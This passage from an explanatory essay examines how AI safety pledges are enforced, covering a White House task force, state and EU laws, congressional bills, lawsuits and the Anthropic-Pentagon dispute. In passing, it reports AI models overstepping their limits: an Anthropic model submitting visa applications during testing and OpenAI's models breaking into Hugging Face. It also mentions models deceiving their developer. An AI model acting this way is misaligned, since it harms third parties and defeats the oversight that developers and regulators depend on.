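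### The task force and its deadlines

Trump assigned follow-up on the accord to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

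The task force had already acted once. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), and the task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that late reports and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the meeting that followed discussed no new laws or rules. One vice chair is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures, which would depend on the companies noticing and admitting them.

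On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

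LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, describes the pledges as voluntary. Either way, the dates make the accord easier to check. An outsider can ask on 1 January which auditor a company has hired, but could not have told when "robust" controls were overdue. The Seoul deadline had a similar effect, although xAI met it with a draft full of placeholders. A company could likewise hire an auditor and give it little to examine, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

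The accord follows other voluntary arrangements. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that an executive order in June let companies show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before release. The order gave the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch. Such a review could make serious problems considerably easier to detect, but officials who found one would have to persuade the company to delay the release.

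### Ten principles and a king

In Britain, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his Scottish residence, in September, and presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, drew up the principles with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists some of the ten principles, including that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

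A few commitments are more specific. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or freedom. An outsider could sometimes tell whether a company had broken that rule, but nobody could determine from "prudence" alone whether a developer should stop a training run.

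The principles set up no inspector, judge or penalty, and it is unclear whom they bind. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, names companies that signed, but Faisal reports that the document lists no signatories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) attributes the gathering to the king's "convening power". He has no political power over the companies, but they come when he invites them. The bishops who gathered lords around relics had a similar ability, and they too obtained public promises. But the bishops could also threaten a man with hell and refuse to bury him, while the king's only comparable sanction is to stop inviting the companies.

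### A standards body run by the industry

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Hassabis, which used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as its model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and inspects and fines them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A federal agency supervises FINRA.

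An AI body without those legal powers would have far less leverage. A developer that failed a test could ignore the result or leave the body. Similarly, a company expelled from Responsible Care could still have made chemicals. An AI body would resemble FINRA only if a law made membership a condition of selling frontier models.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wanted common ways of measuring safety, a channel for reporting failed tests to outsiders and a duty to fix what the testers found. These measures would cover detection and part of the remedy, but someone would still have to punish a company that refused to comply.

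Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. The nuclear industry's peer inspections were similar, but power companies hardly competed for customers. An AI company could delay a rival's launch and take its sales by failing its model, and inspectors might learn trade secrets. The archbishop's league at Bourges shows the danger of letting members enforce a code with nobody above them.

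In a September essay that came before the one on pacing discussed earlier, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside each company and giving them access similar to an employee's. They could see a skipped test or a missing safeguard before release. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away, so they would be most useful if a law protected their access.

### How a framework becomes enforceable

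California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework covering various matters, including their danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for unreleased model weights. The voluntary frameworks already covered much of this.

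Two further duties give the framework legal force. The company must follow the framework it has published, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so. The state's attorney general can take the company to court for breaching either duty. If a company promised in this framework to halt development at a certain threshold and then carried on, it would be breaking the law.

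New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much of the same model and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties directly on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", who must evaluate and test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Its code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework with measurable tiers of risk, to follow it and to proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, not the code, but it can use the code to judge whether a signatory has complied with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

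| Law | How an official could learn of a breach | Who decides | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published documents, incident reports, protected whistleblowers | A court, in a case brought by the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Published documents, incident reports within 72 hours, a new state office | A court, in a case brought by the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
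| AI Act (European Union) | Documents the Commission demands, incident reports, its own tests of models | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fine can be far larger than the American one. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, $1 million is about ten and a half minutes' revenue, while 3 per cent of turnover is $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. If skipping a required test would bring the company $500 million in earlier sales, a certain fine of $1 million would take away only a five-hundredth of that gain. A $1.5 billion fine would deter the company if the chance of paying it were greater than one in three. Several violations could raise the American total, and a finding that a company had lied about safety might drive customers away, but the American fines alone are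 too small to stop a well-funded developer. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost it much more than a fine.

None of these powers has much of a track record. The New York law is not yet in force, and the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026. No developer seems to have been fined so far under California's requirement to comply with a framework.

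The California law lets companies decide what to promise. They choose their own thresholds and can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A legal duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, since "we may consider pausing" is much harder to breach than "we will pause". In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for the California law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy, so it is doubtful that the attorney general could have enforced the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped two months later. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader and might apply to a voluntary policy, but it would not stop a company from openly abandoning one.

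Incident reporting has a similar gap. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. OpenAI's models are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in may have fallen outside the definition. The law does protect certain employees who report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Such rules could help people like the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring, provided that someone outside the company eventually heard from them.

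In princely peaces, a duke could punish a lord under rules that bishops and lords had worked out among themselves. Under SB 53, California similarly enforces limits that companies drafted. But a duke also decided which limits to adopt, and California leaves that choice to each developer. The EU has gone further by setting duties that a company cannot remove by rewriting its own policy. In September, California became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International. The law could help with the problem of auditors who answer only to the companies that pay them.

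### Bills before Congress and Amodei's proposals

By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a company would have to do before it heard from the regulator:

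- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

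Requiring approval before a model is sold puts the burden of delay on the company. It loses sales until it can show that the model is safe, so it has a good reason to produce better evidence. If the regulator instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, the company could sell it while they argued. However, a slow or overcautious regulator could use the approval requirement to hold back useful models too.

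In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, so he was proposing that the law require far more of every company than Anthropic had promised to do alone. This fits the argument Anthropic made when it weakened its pause pledge, that restraint works only if rivals share it.

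According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by imposing costs that only the largest can afford. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends half. A government agency would also have to hire people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for the developers.

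That worry is reasonable when it concerns costs and staffing, but it is a weaker argument against a power to block training, which would most restrict the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. A revenue threshold like California's would also spare small companies. Large developers supporting only mild rules would be a better sign of capture. In September, OpenAI backed an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht described at the time as requiring companies to embed outside evaluators. We don't yet know whether the developers will support stricter bills once these seem likely to pass.

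Bill Gates also called for a standalone AI regulator in an open letter to Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and he could veto a bill. For now, the proposals show what stronger enforcement might look like, and may encourage companies to keep the accord in the hope of avoiding such enforcement.

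### Lawsuits

Courts can act without a new regulator, because someone who has suffered a loss can bring the case. After the Hugging Face break-in, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Duball, they claim that the company broke California's computer fraud law and is responsible even if the models acted autonomously. If they win, the court could order OpenAI to pay damages.

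AI developers already have some reason to worry about lawsuits. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. But a lawsuit starts after the harm, may take years, and requires the injured party to find out what happened and who caused it. The delay weakens the penalty, as it did with medieval curses. A court can at least award money to the people who suffered the loss, whereas the land that Pierre Riculf gave up for a killing went to the Church.

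In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits tried instead to prevent harm by suing the developers under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They cited the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity and asked the court to block work on the most advanced models. If warnings become evidence in such cases, executives may give fewer in public, and outsiders would know even less about the risks.

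Another case could make voluntary restraint legally dangerous. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from jointly limiting supply, because customers then pay more or get less. A joint pause would also limit supply, even if its purpose was safety.

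Rival lords could reassure each other with a public oath, but AI companies that promise each other a pause may have to defend it in court under antitrust law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with shared safety tests. For a pause, a government order covering every company would be legally safer than a private deal and would also bind companies that would never have joined one.

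### Where the medieval comparison breaks down

The most important difference from the medieval case is that modern states can already overpower AI companies. In June 2026 a government order suspended Claude Fable 5 less than a month after Anthropic had put it on general sale, whereas Louis VI needed sixteen years to stop Thomas of Marle. Anthropic was selling a later version of the model by the autumn, so the suspension did not end its business, but it left little doubt that the government could stop the company.

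The Peace of God was therefore necessary because eleventh-century kings lacked force. The United States government has force, but it lacks the political will to use it and reliable knowledge of what companies are doing. If today's governments rely on promises, they do so by choice. Their position could weaken if they come to depend on a few developers for their own defence, because a government will hesitate to suspend a model that protects its networks.

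Enforcement is also limited by borders, so a prince's peace did not apply to lords in the next principality. The problem is larger for AI because a state that restrains its own developers may fear that another state's developers will overtake them. Trump described the contest with China as one with no second place and, according to Rugaber and colleagues, said of working with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" Yet the two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

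Signatories to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure a global agreement that leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Such an agreement would be close to a voluntary code, because no higher authority could enforce it on the states that signed it. The laws of war suggest that it could still hold if each side could detect a breach and respond in kind.

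Penalties are also less effective at preventing accidents than deliberate harm. A knight who burned a village did so on purpose, so a large enough penalty could have deterred him, whereas OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face. A penalty can still make a company more careful, but only up to the value of what it has to lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one in a thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it owns. If removing the risk costs $5 billion, the public would gain from the spending but the company would not. No fine or damages award after the event can close that gap, which is a strong reason to inspect and approve models beforehand.

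Breaches by AI developers are also much harder to see than those by medieval lords. When a lord drove off cattle, everyone in the district knew, and the argument was about whether he had a right to them. A missing safeguard has no such visible effect, and outsiders learned of Anthropic's pauses only from Anthropic. The medieval record is therefore more useful for learning how to punish known offenders than how to discover unknown ones. Factory inspections and emissions reports are better guides to discovery.

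### When the enforcer is the danger

An authority strong enough to discipline AI companies can also use its strength for other purposes. The clearest example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to security.

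In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

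The government has a serious argument on its side. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, so many people would prefer elected leaders to decide how the armed forces use a tool. But the Pentagon could have bought a different model, and a designation warns off other customers as well as ending a contract. Whatever its motive, the government hurt a company that was trying to keep a limit. Rivals would learn from the case that keeping such limits can hurt their business when the state is the customer.

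Medieval princes did something similar when they exempted themselves from the Truce of God. Each restrained other armed men partly because he wanted no restraint on himself. The Truce may well have made the people of Normandy safer, but it did not protect them from the duke.

The task force has the same mixture of roles. Its chair runs the intelligence agencies, which are potential customers for powerful models. Stan reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair building the incident reporting system, is an undersecretary in the defence department. Anthropic would have to report its failures to an official of the department it is fighting in court. A company in that position may fear that an honest report will be used against it, and so report as little as it can.

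Giving safety enforcement to an agency that buys no AI for war or surveillance would reduce the conflict of interest. Published criteria for suspending a model and a quick appeal to a court would also help, by making it harder for an official to punish a company for its opinions or spare one for its donations. Neither protection is complete. Anthropic had access to the courts, but it was still asking judges to reconsider more than two months after the appeals ruling.
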